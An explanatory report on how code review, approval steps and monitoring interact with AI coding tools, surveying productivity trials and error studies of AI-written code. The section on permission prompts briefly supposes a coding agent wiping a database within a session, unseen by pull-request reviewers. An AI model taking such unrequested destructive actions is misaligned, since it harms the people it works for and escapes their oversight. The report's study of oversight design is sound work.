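# How review and approval steps affect speed and errors in AI-assisted software engineering

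## How a software change is checked before and after release

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before the change takes effect. Most large software companies have long required it, along with automated tests and some monitoring of the live system after release. AI tools can now write changes faster than people can read them, and some companies have responded by having other AI systems do part of the review or by skipping review for some changes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long review takes, what it catches, and whether another check would catch the same faults.

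### One change, from request to production

Suppose an online shop wants to give 10% off any order above £50. A programmer adds the rule to the checkout code in a separate copy of the software, so customers don't see it yet. The programmer also writes automated tests, which are small programs that run the new code and compare the result with the expected one. One test puts £60 of goods in a basket and checks that the total is £54. Another puts in £40 of goods and checks that the total is £40. Both tests pass, but they would also pass if the discount stayed on after a customer filled a basket to £60 and then took half the goods out, because neither test removes goods from the basket.

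The programmer then opens a pull request (Meta calls it a diff), which is a proposed change submitted for checking before it joins the shared codebase. A web page shows which lines the change would add and remove, and a server runs the shop's full set of tests. A colleague reads the page and, if they know the basket code, may ask what happens when the basket shrinks, though a busy colleague may just see that the tests passed and click "approve". Once the change is approved, the programmer merges it into the shared codebase, which Meta calls landing.

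Merged code does not always reach customers immediately, because a person or an automatic process must first deploy it, which means installing it on the live ("production") servers. Many companies do this in stages. The shop might send 2% of its customers to the new version for an hour and compare their error messages, abandoned baskets and average discounts with everyone else's. Engineers call this a canary release. If nothing looks odd, the shop extends the new version to all customers and keeps monitoring.

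If someone in the finance team notices two days later that £30 orders are being discounted, the engineers can roll back, which means putting the previous version back on the servers, often within minutes. They can also merge a revert, a change that undoes the earlier one in the codebase, so that the fault does not return with the next deployment. Neither step recovers the money the shop has already lost on those orders.

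The sequence is much the same at Meta. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers there submit tens of thousands of diffs every day, and that each goes through automated testing, code review and canary deployment.

### Four points of oversight

The earliest check can take place while the code is being written. An AI system that writes code may also run commands on the programmer's machine, and many such tools can ask for a person's consent before taking an action, such as deleting a file or connecting to the customer database. This request is called a permission prompt. The person judges the action rather than the finished change. This matters because the tool could write a good discount rule and also wipe a database in the same session, and someone reading the pull request might not know about the wipe.

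The second check is review before merge. The reviewer sees the changed code and the author's explanation, but usually not how the code behaves with real customers. A fault caught at this stage is fairly easy to fix, since the author only has to rewrite the change and wait for another review.

A company can also require approval before deployment. A release manager or the engineer on call decides when merged code goes live, often for several changes at once, and tends to consider timing and readiness more than individual lines. For example, they may consider whether it is the week before Christmas or whether anyone will be around to watch the release. A code freeze is an extreme form of this control over timing. Liu and colleagues report that Meta used to stop merging all code changes, a step before deployment, during major revenue events such as the holiday season, which lowered risk but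 reduced developers' productivity.

The last check is monitoring after release, with rollback if a fault appears. It is the only check that shows what the change does in the real system, including interactions that no one reading the code would have thought of. However, some customers encounter the fault before it is caught. This is often acceptable when a page crashes, because the fault is obvious and rollback fixes it, but rollback comes too late for a leak of customer data. The discount fault falls between these cases because it is noticed only if someone happens to be watching discounts on small orders.

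Oversight design means deciding who or what checks a change, at which of these points, how closely, and with what power to stop it.

- Who checks. This could be a colleague, the person who gave the AI tool its task, a program with fixed rules, or an AI reviewer, meaning an AI system that comments on a change or decides whether to accept it.
- When. Any of the four points will do, alone or together. There is also deferred review, in which a person reads the change after the merge.
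- Which changes. Review coverage is the share of changes that receive any review. It need not be 100%, and some companies now exempt changes they judge to be low-risk.
- How closely. A substantive review contains at least one written comment, and a silent approval contains none. This is a crude way to measure attention, since a careful reader may simply have nothing to add.
- With what power. A reviewer may only advise, or may be able to block the merge. Meta's risk-scoring tool, which estimates how likely a diff is to cause an outage, can block the highest-scoring diffs, with exceptions for emergencies.

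Two companies that both say they "require review" can have very different processes. One might require a senior engineer to approve every change to the checkout before it merges, while the other has an AI reviewer leave comments that the programmer is free to ignore. The second company could learn almost nothing from evidence about the first company's reviews.

### Line completion, coding agents and the share of code AI writes

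The first widely used AI coding tools completed lines. The programmer typed the start of the discount rule, the editor suggested the rest, and the programmer accepted the suggestion or kept typing. A person still put the change together and at least glanced at each piece while adding it. A coding agent instead takes a task in ordinary words, plans the work, edits files, runs commands and submits a whole change. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has described the company's workflow as "truly agentic", with engineers supervising agents instead of prompting for completions, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

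When an agent writes the code, the reviewer of a pull request may be the first person to read it. It also becomes less clear what counts as human review, which normally means reading by someone other than the author. If an agent writes the discount rule and the programmer who asked for it reads and approves it, this could count either as review by a second person or as the author checking their own work. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Pichai's description of the code as AI-generated and "approved by engineers", which could mean either.

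Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the production codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*. By late October, the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) put the share of Claude's own code at 90%. Outside the AI companies, the numbers are lower and less certain. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the code-analysis company Sonar in which 979 people who already used AI at work estimated, on average, that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

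These percentages can't sensibly be averaged, because one covers a company's new code, another covers merged code, and Sonar's is based on personal guesses and includes code that AI only "assisted". Pull request counts have a similar problem. Amplifying (2026) estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for about 514,000 pull requests on public GitHub in one week of August 2026, but it based the estimate on changes that declare the agent's involvement. AI-authored changes are those labelled or detected as mostly the work of an AI tool, so each study's rule for labelling or detecting them matters a good deal.

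Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how much a given share of AI-written code speeds up development, and that the share itself depends on whether throwaway scripts are counted. By autumn 2026, Pichai was calling the percentage "meaningless" at Google because AI now influences every part of the code. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that he pointed to rollbacks instead.

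### Measuring speed and failure

Throughput is the number of changes a person or team completes in a period. Lead time is how long one change takes. DORA, a research programme at Google whose metrics many software companies use, counts lead time from when a programmer commits the code to version control (the system that records every edit) until the code is running in production (Harvey, *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*). Others start counting when the work begins, or stop at the merge. The starting point is unsettled even among DORA's own followers, and Harvey's *DORA 2025* lists a request to clarify it among the year's notable discussions.

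The choice of measure affects how much an AI tool appears to help. Suppose the discount rule takes three hours to write, waits two days for a reviewer, and goes live the next morning. An AI tool cuts the writing time to twenty minutes. Throughput might rise a lot if the programmer uses the spare time to start other changes. Lead time measured from the start of work falls by less than three hours out of about three days, and lead time measured from the commit doesn't change.

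On the failure side, the main measure is the change failure rate:

$$\text{change failure rate} = \frac{\text{deployed changes that need a fix, a rollback or an emergency response}}{\text{all deployed changes}}$$

If the shop deploys 200 changes in a quarter and has to repair or withdraw 8 of them, its failure rate is 4%. Even if the rate stays at 4%, customers will encounter 20 bad changes instead of 8 if AI tools increase the number of changes to 500. DORA calculates the rate per deployment, not per change, so a company that bundles ten changes into each deployment will get a different figure from one that deploys each change separately.

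A production incident is a recorded failure of a live system that affects users or operations. Not every incident is caused by a software change. DORA redefined its measure of recovery time in 2023 because the old version mixed failures caused by software changes with outside events such as a data-centre outage (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*). Liu and colleagues likewise include only outages they can attribute to a single merged code change.

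Such outages are rare, about two per thousand diffs at Meta, which makes them hard to study. At that rate, a team that merges 500 changes a year would average one outage a year, but by chance would have none in about 37% of years. Researchers who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, would need around 12,000 changes in each group by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Many studies therefore count something more common, such as reverts. Reverts are easy to find in a codebase's history, but engineers sometimes revert harmless changes, and they often fix a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it.

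All of these measures become less useful when managers turn them into targets. A programmer who splits the discount rule into three pull requests triples throughput, but the shop gets no extra benefit. Harvey warns against this kind of gaming and against comparing very different applications, such as a mobile app and a mainframe system.

### What different kinds of study can show

The simplest way to use such measures is to compare groups. Researchers count failures among reviewed and unreviewed changes, or survey developers who use AI a lot and those who use it little. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals, a sample size that experiments rarely approach. A comparison can also run over time, as when Pichai cited fewer rollbacks in the four weeks after Google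 launched its Gemini 4 Argon model. Such comparisons can show that two things go together but not that one caused the other, since the groups or periods may differ in many other ways.

When a comparison of reviewed and unreviewed changes is misleading, the usual cause is a selection effect, a difference that comes from how people or changes ended up in each group rather than from the thing under study. Suppose a company sends its 1,000 riskiest changes to human reviewers and releases 1,000 simple ones without review. Without review, 30 of the risky changes would have failed. The reviewers catch 10 of those, so 20 fail. Of the simple changes, 5 fail. The failure rate is 2% with review and 0.5% without, so review appears to quadruple failures, even though it prevented a third of the failures in its group. The same effect can make AI tools look better than they are. If developers give them the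 routine jobs, AI-written changes will look safe because the jobs were routine, whatever the quality of the tool.

A randomised trial assigns by chance which changes get a review, or which tasks a developer may use AI for. With enough changes or tasks, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so a difference too large to be due to chance is an effect of the treatment. However, trials are expensive and often small, and randomisation doesn't control who joins or which tasks they bring. The AI evaluator METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks, randomly choosing where they could use AI. According to EconoTimes, METR said in a February 2026 follow-up that the selection of participants and tasks limited its estimate, as did unreliable time records when developers ran several agents at once.

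Companies seldom let researchers decide by lottery which teams lose their reviewers. When one team changes its practice and a similar team doesn't, a difference-in-differences study compares the change over time in the first (the treated group) with the change in the second:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose the checkout team drops review in March and its change failure rate rises from 4% to 6%. Over the same months, the rate for the search team, which kept review, rises from 4% to 5%. The estimated effect of dropping review is (6 − 4) − (5 − 4), or one percentage point, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the checkout team alone would give two. The subtraction removes fixed differences between the teams and shocks that affect both equally. The estimate is valid only if the two teams' failure rates would have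 changed by the same amount had neither team changed its practice. Researchers can make this more believable by showing that the rates moved together for several periods beforehand, but they can't prove it. If the checkout team dropped review because a deadline was close, the deadline may have caused some of the extra failures, and the estimate would wrongly count them as an effect of dropping review.

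## How much faster AI makes software work, and which part of it

Studies of AI coding tools use "faster" to mean higher throughput, shorter lead time or less time per task. Lead time here means the time from the first line of code to release, and time per task is how long someone works on one piece of code.

The same AI tool can change time per task, throughput, and lead time by very different amounts, and a vendor could quote any of them. Suppose a change takes 10 days: 4 to write, 3 in review, and 3 in testing and release. If the tool halves the writing time, time per task falls by 50%. A developer who starts a new change whenever the last one goes to review will now submit one every 2 days instead of every 4, so throughput doubles if reviewers keep up. But each change still takes 8 days to reach customers, so lead time falls by only 20%.

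Researchers have mostly measured time per task and throughput. Few have measured lead time, the only one of the three that includes the wait for review.

### Time per task

The best-known early figure comes from a trial of GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested lines and whole functions as the programmer typed. In the spring of 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*) hired 95 freelance programmers and randomly gave Copilot to some of them. All were asked to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, with higher pay for finishing sooner. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the control group took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fits the data, ran from 21% to 89%.

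This task suited Copilot well. Everyone started from the same small skeleton, didn't have to fit their code into an existing system, and was done once the code passed twelve automated tests. AI models' training data also probably included many similar servers. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

Google's trial two years later used a more realistic task. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes how 96 of the company's engineers added a logging service to an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines, which meant finding their way around unfamiliar code and updating the build and test files. Half of them could use three AI features, including code completion and edits from plain-language instructions. The engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes, compared with 114 for the rest. Adjusted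 for seniority and daily coding hours, the estimated saving was about 21%, but the interval ran from 40% less time to 3% more. The adjusted difference was not statistically significant, although the unadjusted one was. As in the Copilot trial, the task ended when the tests passed, so neither result includes review by a colleague.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial run by METR, found that AI slowed down 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed real bugs and feature requests from their own projects, and METR then chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took about two hours on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for about five years. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with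 a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The measured time includes the developers' own work before and after review, but not the time they spent waiting for a reviewer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

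Screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to prompt the tool, wait for it and check its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up AI code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to draw strong conclusions about any single cause.

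METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks by 10 developers from the first experiment and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR still thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

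Withholding a few tasks from an experiment can hide a large effect. A developer might have eight tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but 2 with AI. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the experiment will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. It calls its data very weak evidence for the size of any improvement and is redesigning the study, possibly with shorter, more intensive experiments or a return to fixed tasks. So the 19% slowdown is good evidence about early-2025 tools in large codebases the developers already knew, but poor evidence about later tools.

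### Throughput per developer

Companies can avoid some of these recruitment problems by running trials on their own staff. Cui and colleagues analysed three such trials, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each trial gave a random subset of developers access to a code-completion assistant. Their paper, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, reports a 26.08% increase in completed tasks, counted as pull requests, among developers who used the tool. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

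The individual trials gave noisy estimates. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. That analysis covered 1,663 developers at Microsoft but only 311 at Accenture, and *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) quotes its description of its own estimates as "not very precise". The pooled 26% is the best randomised evidence on throughput, but it applies to tools that complete lines of code, and coding agents work quite differently.

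More recent data come from Microsoft. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 of its engineers for 43 weeks of 2025. Removing Copilot from a random group was no longer practical, so they compared each engineer's heavy-use weeks with the same engineer's weeks without it. Their model is

$$\ln E[\text{PRs}_{it}] = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta_1\,\text{coding}_{it} + \beta_2\,\text{browser}_{it} + \gamma_{u(i,t)}$$

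where the left side is the logarithm of the number of pull requests expected from engineer $i$ in week $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ captures that engineer's usual output, and $\delta_t$ captures anything that affected everyone that week, such as a holiday. The next two terms adjust for hours spent in code editors and web browsers. That leaves $\gamma$, the difference associated with the level of Copilot use $u$. In the heaviest weeks, those with at least 165 prompts, suggestions and acceptances, $\gamma$ was 0.340. Since $e^{0.340}$ is about 1.405, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in those weeks than in weeks without Copilot. Light use went with 21% more and moderate use with 39% more.

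The model holds working hours constant, so it would not capture the benefit to an engineer who did the usual amount of work and went home early. A more serious concern is that engineers may use Copilot more in weeks when their work is easier or they are more motivated. Heilman and colleagues tested several versions of this explanation. Using Microsoft's AI in Word, Excel or Teams did not predict more pull requests, and an engineer's Copilot use was associated with only 1–2% more pull requests from teammates, so general enthusiasm for AI and team deadlines are unlikely explanations. Engineers were also not just splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the increase was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files. These tests do not rule out easier tasks of similar size, and the researchers, who all work at Microsoft, accept that only a randomised experiment could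 establish whether Copilot caused the increase.

The outcome also didn't reflect review delays unless they kept a pull request from being completed within 28 days. Each completed pull request counted in the week the engineer created it, so one that waited three weeks for a reviewer counted the same as one merged that afternoon.

### Why the measured results differ

| Study | Tools | Work | Measure | Result with AI |
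|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | New web server, by freelancers | Time per task | 56% less |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's own tools, 2024 | Logging service, by Google engineers | Time per task | 21% less |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | Developers' own open-source projects | Time per task | 19% more |
| METR | Tools of late 2025 | Developers' own open-source projects | Time per task | 18% less (returning), 4% less (new) |
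| *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* | Code completion | Ordinary work at three companies | Throughput | 26% more |
| Heilman and colleagues | Copilot, 2025 | Ordinary work at Microsoft | Throughput at equal hours | 41% more in heaviest-use weeks |

Part of the disagreement arises because some studies measure time saved per task and others measure extra tasks completed. Someone who needs 21% less time per task can do about 27% more tasks in the same hours, because 1/0.79 is about 1.27. The Google trial's result is therefore very close to the pooled 26% from the three companies. On the same scale, the early Copilot trial implies 126% more tasks, far more than any study of ordinary work in the table found.

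The type of task probably explains much of that gap. A small program written from scratch is easy to describe to an AI tool and easy to test, while a change to an old system has to follow conventions that may not be written down. Codebase age matters for the same reason. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests per active developer eventually rose 2.09-fold, though the paper's preferred estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46-fold. Adopting AI raised throughput by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by an estimated 12% in older ones, though the estimate for older codebases was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation.

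The evidence on experience is less consistent. Less experienced developers gained more in the early Copilot trial and in the three company trials. In the Google trial, senior engineers appeared to gain more, but the difference was not significant, and He and colleagues found no significant difference between engineering grades. It may help to separate years in the profession from knowledge of a particular codebase. Even a senior engineer has a lot to look up in an unfamiliar system, and AI can help with that. METR's developers had little to look up, and they reported that the tools missed context the developers took for granted.

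An afternoon-long experiment also can't show what happens once people have reorganised their work around a tool. In He and colleagues' data, the gain after adoption grew from 1.51-fold at three months to 1.99-fold at nine months, but AI models improved over the same period, and the researchers could not separate the effect of better models from that of more practice. METR's early-2025 trial found no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, which is some evidence against practice alone as the cause, at least over that short a time.

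### What developers report

Surveys are cheaper than any of this, but their results vary much more. Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking development work, surveys developers every year. In 2024, it reported that the overwhelming majority had seen no real productivity gain from AI. In 2025, it surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries, and 68% of the developers said AI saved them more than 10 hours a week. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that this share dropped to 26% in the 2026 survey, while Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) gives 25%.

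AI tools improved a great deal over that year, so they probably didn't start saving people less time writing code. The 2026 survey had a smaller sample, of about 1,100 developers and 400 managers, and differences between its respondents and the earlier survey's may account for some of the fall. People may also find it harder each year to imagine doing the same work without AI. But the time saved writing code may now go into other work. In the 2026 survey, 87% of developers agreed that AI helps them write and ship code faster, while 65% reported extra work reviewing AI-generated code.

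Inside IT reports that 72% of the survey's respondents see more friction in development than before AI, and InfoQ reports that 28% see noticeably less. The two figures add up to 100%, so the 72% may include people who noticed no change.

Developers' own estimates can be wrong in either direction. Participants in the early Copilot trial guessed a 35% gain on average, well below the measured gain, while those in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work produced. This distinction is useful because people use AI to do some work quickly that they would otherwise have skipped. METR also cautioned that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

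Telemetry, the automatic recording of what people do in their tools, doesn't rely on memory but can measure the wrong thing. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of respondents said AI tools had made them more productive. Editor logs also showed that the number of characters typed grew by 587 a month among AI users, compared with 75 among non-users. But more typing doesn't necessarily mean more finished software, and a good AI tool might reduce typing.

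### Lead time and its stages

To see how much of a gain in writing reaches customers, it helps to split lead time into stages. Let $W$ be the days spent writing, $R$ the days in review, and $T$ the days in testing and release. If AI makes writing $s$ times as fast and review takes a fraction $g$ longer, then

$$\text{gain in lead time} = \frac{W + R + T}{W/s + R(1+g) + T}$$

For the 10-day change, $W$ is 4 and both $R$ and $T$ are 3. Halving the writing time ($s = 2$) with no change in review cuts the total to 8 days, the 1.25-fold gain from before. If review also takes 20% longer, it rises from 3 days to 3.6, so the total is 8.6 days and the gain is about 1.16-fold. The extra review takes up 0.6 of the two days saved on writing. If review took about 67% longer, it would take up both days. A tool that wrote the code instantly, with review unchanged, would still leave 6 days, a 1.67-fold gain.

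Review could well take longer, because reviewers have more changes to get through and the author may know the code less well and need more time to answer questions. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average review time of a developer's changes rose by about 12% after the developer began using AI. With that figure in place of the 20%, the change would take just under 8.4 days and the gain would be about 1.2-fold.

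"Three days in review" can also include time spent waiting for a reviewer. He and colleagues divide the time from first commit to merge into coding, pickup (the wait until a reviewer starts) and review. If a change waits two and a half days for pickup, then gets twenty minutes of reading and a few hours of back-and-forth, quicker responses from reviewers would save far more time than less careful reading.

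SiliconANGLE's *Devs are spending only 16% of their time coding* (2026) reports Atlassian's finding that developers spend 16% of their time coding. If AI reduced that time to zero and changed nothing else, developers could do at most 1.19 times as much work (1/0.84). The larger throughput gains at Microsoft and elsewhere suggest that AI also helps with other parts of the job, such as understanding existing code and finding bugs, or that Atlassian defines "coding" narrowly.

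As writing code gets faster, review takes up a larger share of the lead time. In the 10-day example, review's share rises from 30% before AI to 42% once writing time has halved and review time has grown by a fifth. Dropping review would have cut the original 10 days to 7, a 1.43-fold gain, while with the AI tool it would cut 8.6 days to 5, a 1.72-fold gain. These figures leave out the harm from any faults that a reviewer would have caught.

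## Whether AI-assisted code contains more errors

The harm a company risks by dropping review depends partly on how many errors its changes contain before that step. Studies of AI-assisted code have reached different results on this. One found 1.7 times as many problems per pull request, while another found no detectable difference in how easily other developers could build on the code. This is partly because some studies count untidy code and others count outages. The unit of measurement also affects the results. Teams that use AI heavily tend to make more and larger changes, so errors can rise per change and per developer while staying level per line.

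### What studies count as an error

| Type of error | What it is | Stage | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review-tool finding | Anything an AI reviewer objects to | Before human review | Pull request |
| Static-analysis warning | A pattern that breaks a fixed rule, which a program can spot without running the code | Before or after review | Change, 1,000 lines or whole project |
| Security weakness | A pattern that an attacker might be able to exploit | Before or after review | Change |
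| Confirmed defect | A fault that someone has checked and recorded | Mostly after review | 1,000 lines, change or developer |
| Failed deployment | A release that needs a fix or a rollback | After review | Deployment |
| Production incident | A recorded failure of the live system | After review | Change or month |

The online shop's discount fault, in which the 10% discount remains after a customer removes goods from the basket, would appear in only some of these counts. A static-analysis program would probably miss it because the code is well formed. An AI reviewer might ask what happens when a customer removes goods. The fault counts as a confirmed defect when the finance team reports it, as a failed deployment if the engineers roll back the release, and as a production incident only if someone records it as one. An unused variable in the same change would trigger a static-analysis warning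 immediately but probably never cause any trouble.

The result can also depend on whether faults are counted per line or per feature. Suppose a person writes a feature in 100 lines with two faults, and an AI tool writes the same feature in 200 lines with four. Both versions have the same number of faults per line, but the AI version has twice as many faults in total. Counting per line is fairer if the AI change is longer because it does more, but misleading if it is longer because the code is wordy.

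### Problems in code awaiting review

The figure of 1.7 comes from CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer. *Our new report* (Loker, 2025) compares 470 open-source pull requests on GitHub. The company labelled 320 as AI-co-authored because they carried signs of an AI tool, and assumed that people alone had written the other 150. CodeRabbit's own system found 10.83 issues per pull request in the AI group and 6.45 in the other, or about 1.7 times as many in the AI group. Readability problems were more than three times as common in the AI group, while logic and correctness problems were 75% more common. Critical and major issues were about 1.4 to 1.7 times as common.

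These figures are issues per pull request, and Loker gives no rate per line. If the AI pull requests were about 70% longer, the two groups would have nearly the same number of issues per line. Loker acknowledges that some pull requests labeled human may contain AI-written code, which would probably make the gap look smaller than it is. CodeRabbit also has a commercial interest in the result, since companies worried about AI-written code are more likely to buy an AI reviewer, and the post ends by inviting readers to try one.

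Researchers without a product to sell have looked for security weaknesses in a similar way. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) examined 675 security-related pull requests by coding agents. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches for insecure code patterns, on each project with and without the proposed change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the change added at least one warning. Over a third of the 853 warnings concerned text-search patterns that can become extremely slow on certain inputs, which an attacker could use to jam a server. Another 13% concerned code that might let an attacker run commands on the machine.

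Maintainers rejected the pull request with the most warnings (109) but merged many others with warnings. Rabbi and colleagues found that agents' security changes quite often contain new weaknesses, but they did not scan similar work by people, so they could not determine whether people's changes contain fewer.

### Warnings that remain after the merge

Review may remove some of these problems, so other researchers have examined only code that projects accepted. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) studied 1,210 merged bug fixes by five coding agents in Python projects. They ran SonarQube, a static-analysis program, on the code before and after each merge and found that 190 of the fixes (16%) introduced at least one issue.

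Most of the 1,190 issues were "code smells", meaning code that works but is harder to maintain, such as the same text repeated in several places. There were 48 bugs, or about 4 for every 100 fixes, though SonarQube gave 41 of them its highest severity rating. The most common bug was a function call with the wrong number of arguments, which typically crashes the program when it reaches that line.

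Cynthia and colleagues found that differences in the number of issues in fixes by different AI agents were no longer statistically significant after dividing by the number of lines changed. Before this adjustment, fixes by Cursor's agent averaged 8.3 issues and those by OpenAI's Codex averaged 0.5, but a single fix accounted for 233 of Cursor's 331 issues. A comparison of AI and human pull requests that ignores their length could be similarly misleading.

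*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of the same kind. It analysed 302,579 commits (saved edits; a pull request may contain several) from 6,299 popular GitHub projects. It treated a commit as AI-authored only if the commit's records named one of five AI tools, for example as a co-author. About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Again, most of the issues (89.3%) were code smells. Only 0.5% of commits introduced a correctness issue, such as a reference to an undefined variable, and 1.7% introduced a security issue.

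The AI-authored commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced more correctness issues than they fixed. They also introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The researchers found 22.7% of the introduced issues still present in the latest version of each project. The share was about the same for issues more than nine months old as for those less than three months old, so time alone doesn't seem to remove them. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 86% of the issues were real.

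It is hard to know whether 9.1% is high, because new code of any origin tends to introduce warnings and neither this study nor the one by Cynthia and colleagues has a human comparison group. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues deliberately left one out because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a supposedly human group would contain an unknown amount of AI-written code. Their sample also includes commits on side branches, some of which may never have been reviewed.

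He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, avoided the labelling problem by comparing whole projects. They used Cursor configuration files to identify 806 open-source projects that had adopted the tool, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not. They then applied a difference-in-differences design to monthly data from January 2024 to August 2025. Relative to the comparison projects, SonarQube warnings rose by 30% after adoption, and code complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 42%. Projects added three to five times as much code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity remained.

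Those figures are totals for each project, and bigger codebases have more warnings, so He, Miller and colleagues fitted a second model that accounted for codebase growth. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, so the projects seem to have gained warnings mainly because they gained code. Complexity was still about 9% higher than in projects that had grown in the same way without Cursor, which suggests that the AI-written code was harder to follow. More warnings and more complexity were also associated with less new code in later months, so the extra warnings may slow later development even if each line is no worse than before.

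The effects on warnings and complexity were larger in projects where the people who edited Cursor's configuration also wrote most of the code, which makes Cursor a more likely cause. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools developers already used. The results may also not apply to companies that require review, because the median project had only three contributors and many changes may have had no second reader.

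### Confirmed defects and later maintenance

Static-analysis warnings flag code that may cause problems, whereas defect logs record problems that people have found. *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses internal development logs from a large Chinese carmaker that had introduced an assistant similar to Copilot. Its difference-in-differences analysis found no statistically significant fall in defect density (defects per unit of code), but the defects were more severe.

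Of the assistant's two main features, chat was associated with more defects and more severe ones, while code completion was associated with fewer defects that were more severe on average. The higher average severity with completion may only mean that it prevented mostly minor defects. For example, if a team has ten minor defects and two serious ones, and completion prevents five of the minor ones, the serious share rises from 17% to 29% with no increase in serious defects. This can't explain the result for chat, where defects also became more common. However, developers may save chat for their hardest problems, which would make it look worse than it is.

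Code without defects can also be hard for the next developer to change. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI assistance affects this in an experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. New developers were then randomly assigned these solutions to extend without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the original author had used AI. A further analysis suggested that any benefit from AI was at most small, and very uncertain.

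The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the extra complexity in the Cursor projects. A program can score higher for complexity without noticeably slowing developers down, particularly if it is one small application. Borg and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2024, when most participants used assistants that completed lines or answered questions, while the Cursor data extend into the period when agents edited many files at once. The first part of the experiment also did not assign AI use at random, so more careful developers could have ended up in one group. One of the quality measures came from CodeScene, which sells code-analysis software and employs the lead author. Even so, the time developers spend on a real task is better evidence of maintainability than a count of warnings.

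### Failures in live systems

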